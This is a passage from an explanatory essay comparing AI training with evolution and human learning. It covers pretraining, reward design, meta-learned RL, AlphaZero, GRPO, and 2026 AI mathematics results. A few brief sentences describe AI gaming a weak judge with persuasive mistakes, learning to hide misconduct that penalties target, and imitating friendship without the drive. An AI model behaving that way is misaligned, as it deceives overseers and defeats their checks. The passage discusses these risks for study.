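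Patel raised a strong objection to the comparison with evolution. The genome is far too small to hold the strengths of all the brain's connections, so evolution seems to pass on a way of acquiring knowledge, while pretraining passes on the knowledge itself. Karpathy agreed that the genome must contain learning algorithms in highly compressed form. But he thinks pretraining fills the network with facts and also builds circuits for general skills, such as in-context learning, because text contains so many patterns to continue. He would like to remove most of the facts and keep the skills, which he calls the cognitive core, since he suspects models rely too much on what they remember.

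Patel used a calculation to show how differently a model treats its training data and its prompt. A 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 model has about 0.07 bits of storage in its parameters for each token of training text. While reading a prompt, it keeps about 320 kilobytes of working memory for each token, 35 million times as much. Those kilobytes can't all be new information, because picking one token from a vocabulary of about 128,000 takes only 17 bits. But with 0.07 bits per token, the model can't store most of its training text word for word, so it has to compress the text into what Karpathy calls a hazy recollection.

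A newborn zebra's ability to run shows that an animal can inherit a very good prior, but not that human text provides an equivalent one. Text clearly doesn't provide one for running, because descriptions of a gallop don't contain the motor commands that move the legs. Karpathy describes language models as "ghosts", imperfect replicas distilled from human documents. He thinks further training might make them more like animals, or they might stay as different from animals as planes are from birds.

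### Oak Lab and the big world

In July 2026, Sutton and Javed left Keen Technologies, the games programmer John Carmack's company, to found Oak Lab, according to The Next Web's *The father of reinforcement learning is leaving Carmack to build his own AI*. Oak Lab aims to build a trillion-parameter agent that learns and plans in real time on 20 watts, about the power a human brain uses. The Decoder's *Turing Award winner Rich Sutton founds Oak Lab to build AI agents* quotes Sutton calling current deep learning methods "weak and inefficient".

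An argument made to Sequoia Capital starts from the "big world hypothesis", which holds that the world is far more complex than any agent in it, partly because it contains other agents that are just as complex. No agent can learn all of it in advance, so each needs a rough model suited to its own surroundings and must keep updating that model as they change. A language model's parameters, however, stop changing when its developers release it.

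Sutton also calls synthetic data, meaning training examples that a computer generates, "a big mistake". He argues that a small program can only produce a small world, and that people still have to judge which examples are useful. Javed gives the example of a drone that navigates by echoes, as a bat does. An expert would have to understand how the task works before generating good training data for the drone, but wouldn't be needed if the drone learned from its own flights. The interviewers pointed out that some makers of self-driving cars train largely in simulation. Javed replied that their engineers keep correcting the simulator whenever it differs from the road, and that an agent should learn its own simulator and correct it itself.

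The Prior-Fitted Language Model from the previous section supports both sides. Training on artificial sequences prepared it well for real languages, but its designers chose the sequence generator's settings based on how well the model did on real text. Javed says such methods depend on this kind of human judgement.

An agent that keeps learning is prone to catastrophic forgetting, in which new training destroys old skills. Sutton calls this problem "totally curable" and proposes two remedies. One is to give every parameter its own learned step size, so that most parameters barely change when a new example arrives. The other is an algorithm called continual backprop, which regularly adds new units with random connections. This replenishes the random variety that an ordinary network has only at the start and gradually uses up, and gradient descent in effect tests which of the new units are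 useful. *The Oak Architecture*, the abstract of a talk on Sutton's design, adds that the agent should continually build its own higher-level concepts. So although Sutton rejects human data as a substitute for evolution, he wants to add something like evolution's variation and selection to gradient descent.

The two founders are closer to Karpathy on pretraining than the 2025 interview suggested. Javed has no objection to any amount of pretraining and says the disagreement is about stopping after it. He also expects agents to learn from human culture as part of their experience. But he doesn't think developers can simply add continual learning to existing models, because a network has to learn its step sizes together with its knowledge and so must train from scratch.

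The big world hypothesis is a good argument for learning after release. It is a weaker argument against starting with human text, since a rough model of the world that needs correction is still better than none. Oak Lab is also far from its goal of running a trillion parameters on 20 watts, which Javed says is impossible with current memory chips. Sutton expects computers to become a hundred times more efficient within ten years, so the goal would require a 2,000-watt version today. Robots also break during trial and error in the physical world. Sutton told 金 (2026), in *重磅｜对话强化学习之父萨顿*, about a "robot kindergarten" in Beijing that aims to build machines that can survive months of experimenting. He was still raising money for Oak Lab at the time.

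### Training as evolution in linguistics

Some linguists go further than Karpathy and argue that training a language model is evolution. Steven Piantadosi, a critic of Chomsky, has claimed that language models refute the idea of an inborn Universal Grammar because they learn grammar without one. In *The Darwinian mind of the machine*, Van Oostendorp and D'Alessandro (2026) reply that his argument confuses maturation, learning and evolution. In maturation, an inborn ability unfolds when a child hears language. In learning, knowledge is built up gradually from outside input. Evolution works through variation and selection over generations. If training a model is evolution, the model's success is not evidence about whether children learn grammar or mature into it.

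Van Oostendorp and D'Alessandro take their scheme from the philosopher Daniel Dennett, who ranked creatures by how they acquire competence. Darwinian creatures have fixed behaviour shaped by selection. Skinnerian creatures learn from reward, Popperian creatures try out actions in their imagination, and Gregorian creatures use tools for thinking, above all language. Van Oostendorp and D'Alessandro class language models as Darwinian creatures whose environment is text written by Gregorian creatures. In their account, random starting parameters provide variation, prediction error provides selection, and the network's design acts as a "digital genome" that limits what can evolve.

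Van Oostendorp and D'Alessandro give the example of a contraction in Dutch. Speakers can shorten *dat is* ("that is") to *das* in "dat is goed", but not in "ik weet wat dat is" ("I know what that is"), where the two words are next to each other but not adjacent in the sentence's structure. Nobody teaches children this rule. A language model can learn it too, because parameters that allow the wrong contraction predict Dutch text less well. Van Oostendorp and D'Alessandro regard this as convergent evolution.

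The argument about children is sound even if the comparison with evolution isn't. A model that needs trillions of words can't show that a child could learn grammar from a few million, whatever name one gives to its training. The comparison has several weaknesses of its own:

- Van Oostendorp and D'Alessandro define evolution as blind variation and selection across a population. Gradient descent usually works on one network and calculates each change in advance.
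- They suggest that a model goes through more generations than life on Earth has. With 4 million tokens per update, a run of 15 trillion tokens makes about 3.75 million updates, and a bacterium that divides once a day has that many generations in about 10,000 years.
- They estimate, using ChatGPT, that a person would need 2,855 years to read the training data of GPT-3, and call this close to an evolutionary scale. It is little more than a hundred human generations.

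Comparing pretraining to evolution also obscures why pretraining takes relatively little compute. The training text gives the model the correct next word at each step, whereas selection never shows an organism the right answer. Language had to arise during human evolution, but a model trains on billions of finished examples of it, so its grammar resembles ours partly because it copied ours.

Van Oostendorp and D'Alessandro propose tests of their view. If training produces something like Universal Grammar, a trained model should learn an unfamiliar human language from little data, but struggle with an invented language that breaks the rules all human languages share. It should also be able to judge, as native speakers can, whether a construction is grammatical even when it hardly occurs in trillions of words. Passing these tests would show that the model's grammar goes beyond copying, but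 not that the grammar had evolved.

### Transmission and innovation

Eunice Yiu, Eliza Kosoy and the developmental psychologist Alison Gopnik argued in 2023 that language models are best compared to writing, printing and libraries, which are cultural technologies that pass on what people have already discovered. Children imitate too, but they also explore the world to find out what is true, so they can discover things that nobody has told them.

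To separate the two abilities, the researchers asked people and language models to choose tools. In one problem, someone has to draw a circle without a compass and can use a ruler, a teapot or a stove. The ruler is most closely associated with a compass, but the teapot has a round base to trace. When asked which objects belong together, the best models did about as well as people. When asked to solve the problem, children aged three to seven chose the useful object about 85 percent of the time and adults about 95 percent. GPT-4, the best of the models, did so about 76 percent of the time, and some older models did far worse.

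This is evidence of a difference between the two tasks, but not of a fixed limit. GPT-4 was already within ten percentage points of the children, and its lead over older models suggests that the weakness was shrinking. The questions were also in words, so a child who knows the shape of a teapot from handling one may have an advantage that has little to do with innovation.

Gopnik's laboratory also uses a machine that lights up when the right blocks are on it. Sometimes any one of several blocks will do, and sometimes it takes two together. Young children are good at discovering the second kind of rule by experiment, and often better at it than adults, who tend to assume that a single block is the cause. In 2025, Anthony GX-Chen and colleagues gave later language models a text version of this task. The models readily found rules that involved one block, but had trouble when two had to work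 together. Their errors were more like those of adults than of children, as one might expect of models trained on what adults write.

The Decoder's *Turing Award winner Richard Sutton says pure generative AI can't do real science* reports Sutton's argument that imitation falls short because discovery takes variation, evaluation and selective retention. A language model produces plenty of variation, but without evaluation it has no way to select its good new ideas, so they are lost. The evaluation can come from a person who picks the best of several pictures, or from a clear test, such as whether a game ends in checkmate, a proof is valid or a program runs. Sutton accepts that systems with such tests, including the proof-finder AlphaProof and the programming agent Claude Code, can make true discoveries.

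On this account, the claim that language models transmit but don't innovate is true only of models that imitate without testing their own ideas. AlphaEvolve is a small example of a system that innovates by automatically testing its proposals. It is unclear how far this extends to subjects in which nobody has a reliable test.

### The Ingenia theorem

A more radical argument holds that no system could learn human-like thinking from data. Iris van Rooij and colleagues say they prove this in *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science* (2024). They imagine an engineer, Dr. Ingenia, who has ideal conditions and can use any learning method. Guerzhoy (2024) sets out the theorem and disputes it in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible*.

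The engineer's task, called AI-by-Learning, starts with a source of examples. Each example pairs a situation s with a human behaviour b, and the source draws them from a probability distribution D. She must find an algorithm A, with a description no longer than K, that satisfies

Pr[A(s) ∈ B_s] ≥ |B_s|/|B| + ε(n).

B is the set of all possible behaviours, B_s is the set of behaviours suitable in situation s, and n is the size of the situation. The fraction on the right is the chance that a random behaviour is suitable. If 4 behaviours out of 100 are suitable, random choice succeeds 4 percent of the time, and the algorithm only has to do slightly better. The margin ε may shrink as n grows, but no faster than some power of 1/n. The engineer's method may also fail often, as long as its chance of success shrinks no faster than that.

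The theorem states that this undemanding task is intractable, meaning that the time it takes grows too fast with n for any practical method. The proof relies on a problem already known to be intractable, called Perfect-vs-Chance. It provides samples that each consist of a string of n bits and a one-bit answer, and guarantees that one of two things is true. Either some short, efficient program predicts every answer, or no short program does noticeably better than a coin toss. The problem is to tell which. The argument then runs as follows:

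1. Suppose that a fast method for AI-by-Learning exists.
2. Give it the samples from Perfect-vs-Chance, with the strings as situations and the answers as behaviours.
3. Test the program it produces on fresh samples. If a perfect program exists, the method will produce one that beats chance after a reasonable number of attempts. If none exists, nothing it produces can.
4. The test therefore solves Perfect-vs-Chance quickly. Since no fast solution exists, neither does the fast learning method.

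The testing in the third step requires little data. About 90,000 fresh samples are enough to tell 51 percent from 50 percent with 99 percent confidence.

Guerzhoy objects that the meaning of D changes during the proof. D begins as the distribution of human behaviour, but in the second step it becomes any distribution that a computer can sample from quickly, because the samples of Perfect-vs-Chance need not have anything to do with people. A method could fail on those samples and still learn human behaviour. The proof establishes only that no method can learn every pattern that an efficient program could produce, which computer scientists have long known.

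He supports this by pointing out that nothing in the proof depends on the examples being human behaviour. The proof would therefore equally show that no network can learn to classify the photographs in ImageNet, a standard collection that networks learned to classify years ago, or even to tell bright pictures from dark ones. Both tasks are learnable because their data has structure, and so does human behaviour. For example, someone who plays chess follows the rules of chess.

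Van Rooij and her colleagues partly answer this by requiring that a computer be able to sample from D efficiently, so D is never completely arbitrary. Guerzhoy replies that this restriction still allows countless distributions that no human could produce, including ones full of ungrammatical gibberish. To repair the proof, someone would have to define human behaviour mathematically and show that learning it, in particular, is hard.

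A defender might argue that people can carry out any algorithm, including the scrambling functions of cryptography, whose outputs no learner could predict from examples. Guerzhoy answers that people do such calculations with pen and paper. The learning problem may become easy if the data includes their working, and it becomes artificial if the working is left out. He adds that learners have priors, and that a suitable prior could make human behaviour learnable even if a blind search would fail. He does not claim to have shown that such a prior exists.

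Evolution produced human minds with limited resources, but this doesn't directly contradict the theorem. Dr. Ingenia has to match a target that already exists, while evolution had no target, and any minds it produced would have counted as a success. Making something complicated can be much easier than working out from samples how to make it again. For example, a computer can encrypt a message instantly, but an observer who sees only the encrypted messages can't learn to do the same.

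Valiant's model of evolution has a target, and any class of functions that can evolve in it is also learnable from examples with reasonable resources. If human thinking can't be learned from data, it belongs to no class that can evolve in the model. Evolution would then have reached it by luck, by an enormous search, or by a route the model leaves out.

Children are a more direct test. Each child learns to behave like a human within a few years, from limited experience and a prior that fits in less than a gigabyte of DNA. The task is evidently feasible for a learner with that prior. The theorem gives no reason why an artificial network couldn't have an equally good prior, although finding it might be as hard as evolution's search.

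## Rewards, drives and learning beyond human examples

A prior gives a learner a good start but does not set its goals, which animals also inherit. Pain, hunger, curiosity and the wish for company push a young animal towards some experiences and away from others, so they act as a reward function for what it learns during its life. A system trained only to predict text has none of these drives. Some researchers think such drives are the main thing AI lacks, while others think engineers can supply rewards instead.

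### An inherited sense of good and bad

Ackley and Littman (1992), in *Interactions between Learning and Evolution*, built a simulated world in which evolution could produce such drives. The simulation dates from 1991. Its agents look for plants to eat, avoid carnivores and walls, and can hide in trees. Each agent has two simple neural networks. The action network turns what the agent senses into a move. The evaluation network turns the same input into a single number that rates the agent's situation. Agents inherit both networks, but only the action network changes during life. After each move, the agent compares its new rating with the last one,

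r = E(now) − E(before),

and reinforcement learning makes the move more likely in future if r is positive and less likely if it is negative.

An agent whose evaluation network rates carnivores highly will learn to approach them, and will probably die before it has many offspring. Selection therefore favours evaluation networks that lead agents to learn useful behaviour, without anyone specifying that plants are good and carnivores are bad.

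Ackley and Littman reported few settings and no statistical tests. In *Survival Dynamics of Neural and Programmatic Policies in Evolutionary Reinforcement Learning*, Roupassov-Ruiz and Zuo (2026) rebuilt the world and ran each kind of agent 4,000 times, for up to 2,000 steps per run. They also tried agents that used short lists of adjustable if-then rules instead of neural networks. The table gives the average number of steps before the last agent died.

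| | Neural networks | Rule lists |
|---|---|---|
| Learning and evolution | 1,075 | 1,277 |
| Learning only | 1,015 | 1,149 |
| Evolution only | 837 | 1,013 |
| Neither (fixed random weights) | 905 | – |

Agents that moved at random lasted 864 steps. Combining evolution with learning worked best for both kinds of agent, but evolution added only 60 steps over learning alone for neural networks and 128 for rule lists. Switching from networks to rules made a bigger difference than adding evolution to either. The cap of 2,000 steps may have hidden some of evolution's contribution, because selection needs many generations to shape a drive.

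*Evolution of Rewards for Food and Motor Action* (2024) simulates agents that each inherit a slightly mutated copy of their parent's reward function and learn to earn that reward during their lives. Like animals, the agents reproduce and can die of hunger or old age, and no central procedure picks the parents.

### Why the best reward differs from fitness

The obvious reward for an evolved learner would be fitness itself. Singh, Lewis and Barto (2009), in *Where Do Rewards Come From?*, showed that another reward can produce fitter agents. They defined the optimal reward function as

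r* = argmaxᵣ E[F(h)],

where h is the life history of an agent that learns from reward r in a randomly chosen environment, and F is the fitness of that history. The agent never sees F. It learns only from r.

In their first experiment, an agent lives for 75,000 steps in a grid of 36 squares, with food in one corner and water in another. Eating adds one point of fitness. Drinking adds none, but a thirsty agent cannot eat. After drinking, it has a 10 percent chance of becoming thirsty again at each step. The locations of food and water change from one environment to the next, so the agent has to learn them.

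The researchers tested 3,240 reward functions. Rewarding only the state that follows a meal produced very poor results. The best function was as follows.

| State | Reward |
|---|---|
| Hungry and thirsty | −0.05 |
| Hungry, not thirsty | −0.01 |
| Not hungry, thirsty | 1.0 |
| Not hungry, not thirsty | 0.5 |

A hungry agent loses an extra 0.04 reward per step for being thirsty, although thirst has no direct effect on fitness. Every reward function that beat the best fitness-based one included a penalty of this kind. When the penalty was too large, the agent drank often and ate too little.

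The second experiment produced something like curiosity. Food was inside two boxes, and an agent had to open a box and eat at the very next step, before the food escaped. In one version, the boxes stayed empty for the first 10,000 steps of a 20,000-step life. The best of 54,000 reward functions made opening boxes rewarding in itself. Agents that learned from it opened boxes while the boxes were still empty, so they could eat as soon as food appeared. Agents with a fitness-based reward had to start learning to open them at that point.

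Given unlimited time, the learning method in these experiments would find the best behaviour for any of these rewards. A better inner reward helps because a lifetime limits how long learning can take. However, Singh and colleagues found their rewards by trying every candidate, so the experiments show which rewards selection would favour but not how easily it would find them.

### Three claims about what AI lacks

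Steven Byrnes argues in *We need a field of reward function design* that the human brain is a reinforcement learning system in a broad sense, with its reward function mainly in the hypothalamus and brainstem, though he accepts that neuroscientists dispute this. A reward function takes very little code but has an enormous effect. If AlphaZero received +1 for losing a board game and −1 for winning, it would become superhuman at losing. Byrnes complains that a 300-page textbook on reinforcement learning may have only a few paragraphs on what the reward should be.

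He also says that a person can learn to drive with about 30 hours of practice, while teaching an AI to drive took dozens of experts, 15 years and $5 billion. This comparison is lopsided because it sets one learner's practice against an industry's research effort and leaves out the learner's childhood and evolutionary history.

Adam Marblestone, a neuroscientist who heads the research organisation Convergent Research, suggests in Patel's interview *Adam Marblestone* (2025) that AI researchers have neglected loss functions. A language model mostly learns to predict the next token, whereas evolution may have given the brain many objectives, each for a particular region and stage of development, which together make up a curriculum.

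This would help explain how a small genome can produce a capable brain. Patel observes that a reward function can be a single line of code, and that a thousand lines take little space. At 50 characters a line, they come to about 400,000 bits, or 0.006 percent of the genome's capacity. Even Worden's strict limit of 5 kilobytes for the difference between human and chimpanzee brains would allow about 100 lines.

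*The Sweet Lesson of Neuroscience*, Marblestone's essay in Asterisk, gives some biological evidence. A disproportionate number of the mouse brain's cell types are in the hypothalamus, midbrain and brainstem, as one would expect if evolution had put its detailed instructions there. This evidence is suggestive but ambiguous, since the same regions also control breathing, temperature and reflexes. Fruit flies have about 20 kinds of dopamine neurons, which send different teaching signals to different parts of their learning centre. In young songbirds, dopamine neurons respond to how closely a note matches a tutor's song, and this error signal is suppressed when the bird sings to a mate.

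Ilya Sutskever, who co-founded OpenAI and now runs Safe Superintelligence, takes a more cautious position in Patel's interview *Ilya Sutskever* (2025). He recalls reading about a man who lost his emotions through brain damage. He could still talk well and solve puzzles, but he took hours to choose his socks and made terrible financial decisions. Sutskever suggests that emotions shape a person's value function, which predicts how much reward will follow, whereas a reward function scores what happens. For example, a chess player who loses a piece knows that something has gone wrong long before losing the game.

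However, Sutskever says that anything a value function makes possible can be done without one, only more slowly. He thinks the deeper problem is that AI models generalise much worse than people do. People learn mathematics and programming well, although these skills are too recent for evolution to have prepared anyone for them. He takes this as a sign that people have a better general way of learning, and not just helpful inherited instincts. Of the three, he gives the least support to the idea that evolved rewards are the missing ingredient.

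### How genes could specify a wish for respect

Sutskever told Patel that he could not explain how evolution produced social desires. A gene can help connect a smell sensor to a reward circuit, but there is no sensor for being respected. He considered whether the genome might reward activity at a fixed location in the brain, then rejected the idea because children who lose half their brain still develop the usual regions in the other half.

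Marblestone thinks Byrnes has an answer. Byrnes divides the brain into a learning subsystem, which includes the cortex and starts out knowing little, and a mostly fixed steering subsystem, which supplies the rewards and reflexes. The process might work like this for a fear of spiders:

1. A small dark thing moves quickly towards a child. The steering subsystem has simple visual detectors of its own, and they trigger a flinch.
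2. A group of neurons in the learning subsystem, which Byrnes calls a Thought Assessor, learns to predict the flinch from whatever else was active in the brain just before it.
3. The child's concept of a spider turns out to be a good predictor, so its connection to the Thought Assessor grows stronger.
4. Later, someone says there is a spider on the child's back. The word activates the concept, the Thought Assessor predicts a flinch, and the child feels fear without seeing anything.

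The same process could connect innate signs of friendliness or anger to learned ideas such as "colleague" and "reputation". The genome would need to specify only the simple detectors and the rule for learning predictions. Asterisk acknowledges that the details are unconfirmed and that testing them may require large new brain-mapping projects.

### Designing and learning rewards

Engineers do not have to copy these drives if they can find other rewards that train a model equally well. They can write a reward by hand, as in a board game, or train a second model to predict which answers people prefer. They can also automate the search for a reward. Researchers have used gradients to tune an agent's inner reward by calculating how a small change in it would alter the agent's lifetime fitness. This method requires a known formula for fitness that allows the calculation.

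*Discovering State-of-the-art Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (Oh, Kemaev and colleagues, Nature, 2025) describes a more ambitious project, which replaced the hand-written learning rule. Researchers normally decide what a reinforcement learning agent should predict and write an equation for its loss. In this project, the agent makes extra predictions with no assigned meaning, and a second network, the meta-network, computes the loss from those predictions and the agent's rewards.

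The meta-network starts with random weights, so its first learning rule is useless. A large population of agents learns using this same rule, each in its own environment. The researchers measure how well the agents do and compute a meta-gradient, which shows how to change the meta-network so that agents trained with it would do better. Repeating this gradually improves the rule.

The researchers trained the first version, Disco57, on 57 Atari games and tested it on two unfamiliar collections of tasks, ProcGen and DMLab-30. They later added those collections to the training, for a total of 103 environments, to produce Disco103. They also tested both versions on other unfamiliar games, including NetHack and the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban. The discovered rules matched or beat the best human-designed methods on several benchmarks, and they improved as the number and variety of training environments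 grew. The researchers found that some of the agents' predictions concerned large rewards that were about to arrive.

This built on a smaller system from *Discovering Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (Oh et al., 2020), which trained only on toy tasks but still produced a rule that worked on Atari games. It also learned its own alternative to value functions.

Evolution produced the learning rule in animals, and gradient descent in the outer loop produced one in these experiments. This is good evidence that natural selection isn't the only process that can. But the games still supplied the score, so the system discovered how to learn from rewards without having to discover which outcomes should be rewarding, which is the part that concerns Byrnes.

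*Deep Differences Between AIs and Evolved Species*, an online supplement to the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argues that gradient descent would not produce human drives even in a copy of humanity's ancestral environment. Early humans benefited from looking like good friends. The genome was too small to encode a complete guide to faking friendship, so genes for real friendship were a simple solution. Gradient descent adjusts every parameter directly and can store a vast number of social patterns, which makes this shortcut less necessary. A model could learn to imitate a good friend without having a drive for friendship, just as it can learn to predict what drunk people say without being drunk.

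The argument is plausible for networks trained in the usual way, though engineers could impose their own bottleneck, as Shuvaev and colleagues did. But the argument is about mechanism, and a system without human feelings might still match human capabilities, as long as it has some other signal of which attempts are good.

### AlphaZero

The best-known early demonstration was AlphaZero, which DeepMind introduced in 2017. It had the rules of chess, shogi and Go, but no human games to learn from. Its network took a board position and produced a probability p for each move, along with a value v between −1 and 1 that predicted the result. Training repeated three steps:

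1. Before each move, the system explored many possible continuations, using p to choose which to look at and v to judge where they led. This search produced better move probabilities, π, than the network had given on its own.
2. The system played whole games against itself in this way. Each game ended with a result z of 1 for a win, 0 for a draw or −1 for a loss.
3. Gradient descent adjusted the network to reduce (z − v)² − Σ π ln p, so that its values came closer to the real results and its move probabilities closer to those found by searching.

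As AlphaZero's network improved, its search improved too, which gave the network better targets to learn from. The program started from random play and overtook Stockfish, then one of the strongest chess programs, after about four hours of training on thousands of specialised chips.

AlphaZero showed that a network trained by gradient descent could far exceed human ability at board games without any human examples. Its value function gave it guidance at every position instead of only at the end of the game. But board games have exact rules, an opponent that is always available and an indisputable winner, and most human activities have none of these.

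### Learning from answers that a computer can check

Developers now train language models on problems whose answers a program can check, such as a sum with a known result, a piece of code with tests or a formal proof. GRPO, one of the standard methods, works as follows:

1. The model receives a problem and writes several separate attempts, each perhaps thousands of tokens long.
2. The checker gives each attempt a reward r of 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong.
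3. The method compares each reward with the others in the group, using the formula A = (r − mean)/(standard deviation).
4. Gradient descent makes every token in an attempt more likely if A is positive, and less likely if A is negative.

Suppose two of eight attempts are right. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.433, so each right attempt gets A = 1.73 and each wrong one gets −0.58. If all eight fail, every A is 0 and the model learns nothing from the problem.

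Learning therefore depends on how often the model succeeds at the start. A model that solves a problem a quarter of the time will have at least one success in about 90 percent of its groups of eight attempts, while a model that solves it one time in a thousand will have one in fewer than 1 percent. Pretraining on human text raises the chance of success enough for learning to begin. Evolution instead produced thirst, curiosity and other drives that reward an animal long before it reproduces.

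The method extracts little information from each attempt, since a pass or fail gives at most one bit about an answer of 10,000 tokens. It also gives every step in a successful attempt the same credit, including pointless detours. Marblestone told Patel that this is a crude form of reinforcement learning even by the standards of ten years earlier, when Atari-playing systems learned to predict long-term rewards. Sutskever proposes adding a value function that detects a dead end after, say, a thousand steps of thought and immediately gives the model a signal.

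The method's great advantage is that the checker does not compare answers with human-written text, so a model that finds a proof no mathematician has thought of gets the full reward. In pretraining, the same proof would count as an error wherever it differed from the human text.

### The mathematics of 2026

Mathematics provides the clearest evidence that such systems have gone beyond their human sources. In 1946, Paul Erdős proposed the unit distance conjecture, which says that the maximum number of pairs exactly one unit apart among n points in a plane grows only slightly faster than n. An internal OpenAI model disproved it in May 2026. Nine outside mathematicians verified the disproof, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI shifts the boundary of automated reasoning...* (2026).

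By July, work with Anthropic's model Fable had produced a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture. The conjecture concerns maps built from polynomials, such as one that turns three numbers into three others. The Jacobian determinant measures how much the map stretches volume at each point. According to the conjecture, if this determinant is the same non-zero number everywhere, another polynomial map can reverse the original. The counterexample shows that this is false in three or more dimensions. Checking it requires only calculating the determinant and finding two inputs that give the same output. In *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (2026), the mathematician Terence Tao noted that it is extremely quick to verify but very unlikely to turn up in a brute-force search. The model must therefore have had some way of narrowing the search.

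On October 18, OpenAI's models proved the local smoothing conjecture, a 1991 problem about how sharply waves can focus. A version in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every logical step, was ready the next day. The result implies two other central conjectures in every dimension, including the Kakeya conjecture, which concerns how little room is needed to turn a needle. Human mathematicians had settled the Kakeya conjecture in three dimensions only the year before. OpenAI's *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* (2026) presents the proof.

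The Riemann hypothesis, from 1859, states that all the nontrivial zeros of the zeta function have a real part of exactly 1/2. These zeros determine how irregularly the prime numbers are spread, so the hypothesis tightly limits how far the number of primes up to a given point can stray from a simple estimate. A weaker version, the quasi-Riemann hypothesis, says that the real parts stay below some fixed number less than 1. Quanta Magazine's *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (2026) reports that AI had proved the weaker version by October and that human experts had worked through the argument.

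Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced a proof of the full Riemann hypothesis on November 20, which he found by working with Claude. MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026) summarises his account, in which he started in a simpler setting, then steered the work towards another where he thought two ideas might combine. Claude supplied a crucial step near the end. The proof also covers a wider family of functions related to the zeta function.

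*An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* (Williams, 2026) reports that the proof is 17 million lines of Lean, probably more than people have ever written in the language. Independent mathematicians confirmed it the next day with several proof-checking programs. No readable version exists yet. *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics* (Romero, 2026) reports that Alpöge's attempt to produce one passed 250,000 pages, which he called an "unreadable travesty of slop". A proof-checker tests only whether an argument is valid, so training a system on its verdicts doesn't reward readable proofs.

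These results partly answer the question about capability, because systems trained by gradient descent have solved problems that the people who wrote their training data could not. The systems relied on centuries of human mathematics, as every mathematician does. The Riemann proof also depended on a person's direction, so it is evidence of what the model and a mathematician can do together. None of the four results separates the contribution of reinforcement learning from those of pretraining and long searches on the problem itself.

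### Why checkable subjects come first

Checking a proof is much easier than finding one. A computer can do it with little computation, as often as necessary, and a failed attempt harms nobody. Yates (2026) points out in *AI may have helped solve the most famous problem in maths* that Lean is a far stricter test than asking another language model whether an argument looks convincing. Strictness matters in training because a model learns whatever earns the reward. If a weak judge accepts persuasive mistakes, training will produce more of them. Byrnes similarly worries that a penalty for misconduct works only when someone catches the misconduct, and may teach a system to hide it.

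Reliable checks also encourage narrow skill. In November 2025, Sutskever described models that excelled at difficult tests but fixed one bug by introducing another, then brought back the first when asked to fix the second. Developers choose the training tasks and may take inspiration from the tests they want a model to pass. Sutskever told Patel to imagine one student who practises competitive programming for 10,000 hours and another who does well after 100 hours. He compares AI models to the first student and expects the second to have the better career.

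People can learn from much less formal feedback. Patel observes that a junior researcher picks up a mentor's way of thinking from conversations and shared code, without a score for each step. Sutskever attributes a learner driver's progress to an inner sense of how well they are driving. Evolved drives may matter most for skills like these, where there is no checker but a person can still tell that something is going badly.

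### A test with the knowledge of 1911

A new proof can still use methods that are common in the training data. *'It's Soon'* (The Free Press Journal, 2026) reports that Demis Hassabis, the founder of DeepMind, has proposed a test of a deeper kind of discovery. Researchers would train a system only on what was known in 1911 and see whether it could derive general relativity, the theory of gravity that Albert Einstein completed in 1915.

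Many of the ingredients of general relativity existed by 1911. Einstein had published special relativity and had realised that gravity and acceleration feel the same to someone in a closed room. Mathematicians had worked out the geometry of curved spaces. Astronomers knew that Mercury's orbit turns by about 43 arcseconds per century more than Newton's theory predicts. Nobody yet had the idea that matter curves space and time, or the equations to describe how.

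The test would be partly checkable even without new observations. For a planet whose orbit has average radius a and eccentricity e, general relativity gives an extra turn per orbit of

6πGM / (c²a(1 − e²)),

where G is the gravitational constant, M is the Sun's mass and c is the speed of light. For Mercury this comes to 5.0 × 10^−7 radians, and about 415 orbits a century make 43 arcseconds, with no adjustable constants. A system with the right theory could therefore confirm it against data from before 1911. But nothing would tell it that it was getting closer while it was still looking for the theory, so a value function or something like scientific taste would have to guide it.

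Success would be strong evidence that such a system can form new concepts, provided no later knowledge had leaked into its training. Leaks would be hard to prevent, because modern editions of old books contain later notes, and developers who know the answer might favour old texts or training tasks that point towards it.

Failure would be harder to interpret. Far less text survives from before 1911 than today's models train on, so a weak result might reflect a lack of data. Almost no physicists of the time came close to the theory either, so a system could fail and still be as capable as most of them. A series of tests with different cutoff dates would be more informative. For example, researchers could ask a system trained on text up to 1840 to explain the irregular motion of Uranus, and check whether it predicts a planet where astronomers found Neptune in 1846.

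## Whether equal performance means equal mechanisms

Two systems can give the same answers while working differently inside. This is hard to investigate in a large network, because nobody can check its answer to every possible input or see what each of its billions of parameters contributes. In *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning*, Kumar, Clune and colleagues (2025) studied networks small enough to allow both. They compared a network that people had bred over many generations with one trained by gradient descent to produce the same output.

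### Networks that draw pictures

The bred network came from Picbreeder, a website where visitors bred images. A visitor saw 15 images, picked one or more as parents and received a new set with random changes. Visitors could publish an image for others to breed further. Most images of this kind are shapeless blobs, but visitors found thousands of interesting ones, including a skull, a butterfly and an apple.

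A small neural network called a compositional pattern-producing network generated each image. It takes a pixel's x and y coordinates and its distance from the centre, and outputs that pixel's hue, saturation and brightness. Running the network on every pixel draws the whole image, so the image is a complete record of the network's outputs.

Each neuron applies a simple function to its input. A sine wave produces repeating stripes, for example, and a bell curve produces symmetry. Picbreeder's bell curve is

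g(x) = 2e^(−x²) − 1,

which has the same value at x and −x. At both 0.5 and −0.5 it is about 0.56. If the rest of the network receives x only through a neuron of this kind, the left and right halves of the image will match.

Breeding started with very small networks. Mutations changed the weights and sometimes added a neuron or a connection, so later networks built on patterns from earlier ones.

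A hidden neuron also has an activity level at every pixel, so researchers can draw each neuron as a picture and see how the network builds its image layer by layer.

### Two ways to draw a skull

Kumar and colleagues took the network behind the Picbreeder skull and rearranged it into regular layers without changing what it computed. They then gave a second network the same layers and functions but random weights, and trained it by stochastic gradient descent (SGD) to match the colours of all 65,536 pixels. After 100,000 steps, the two skulls looked the same.

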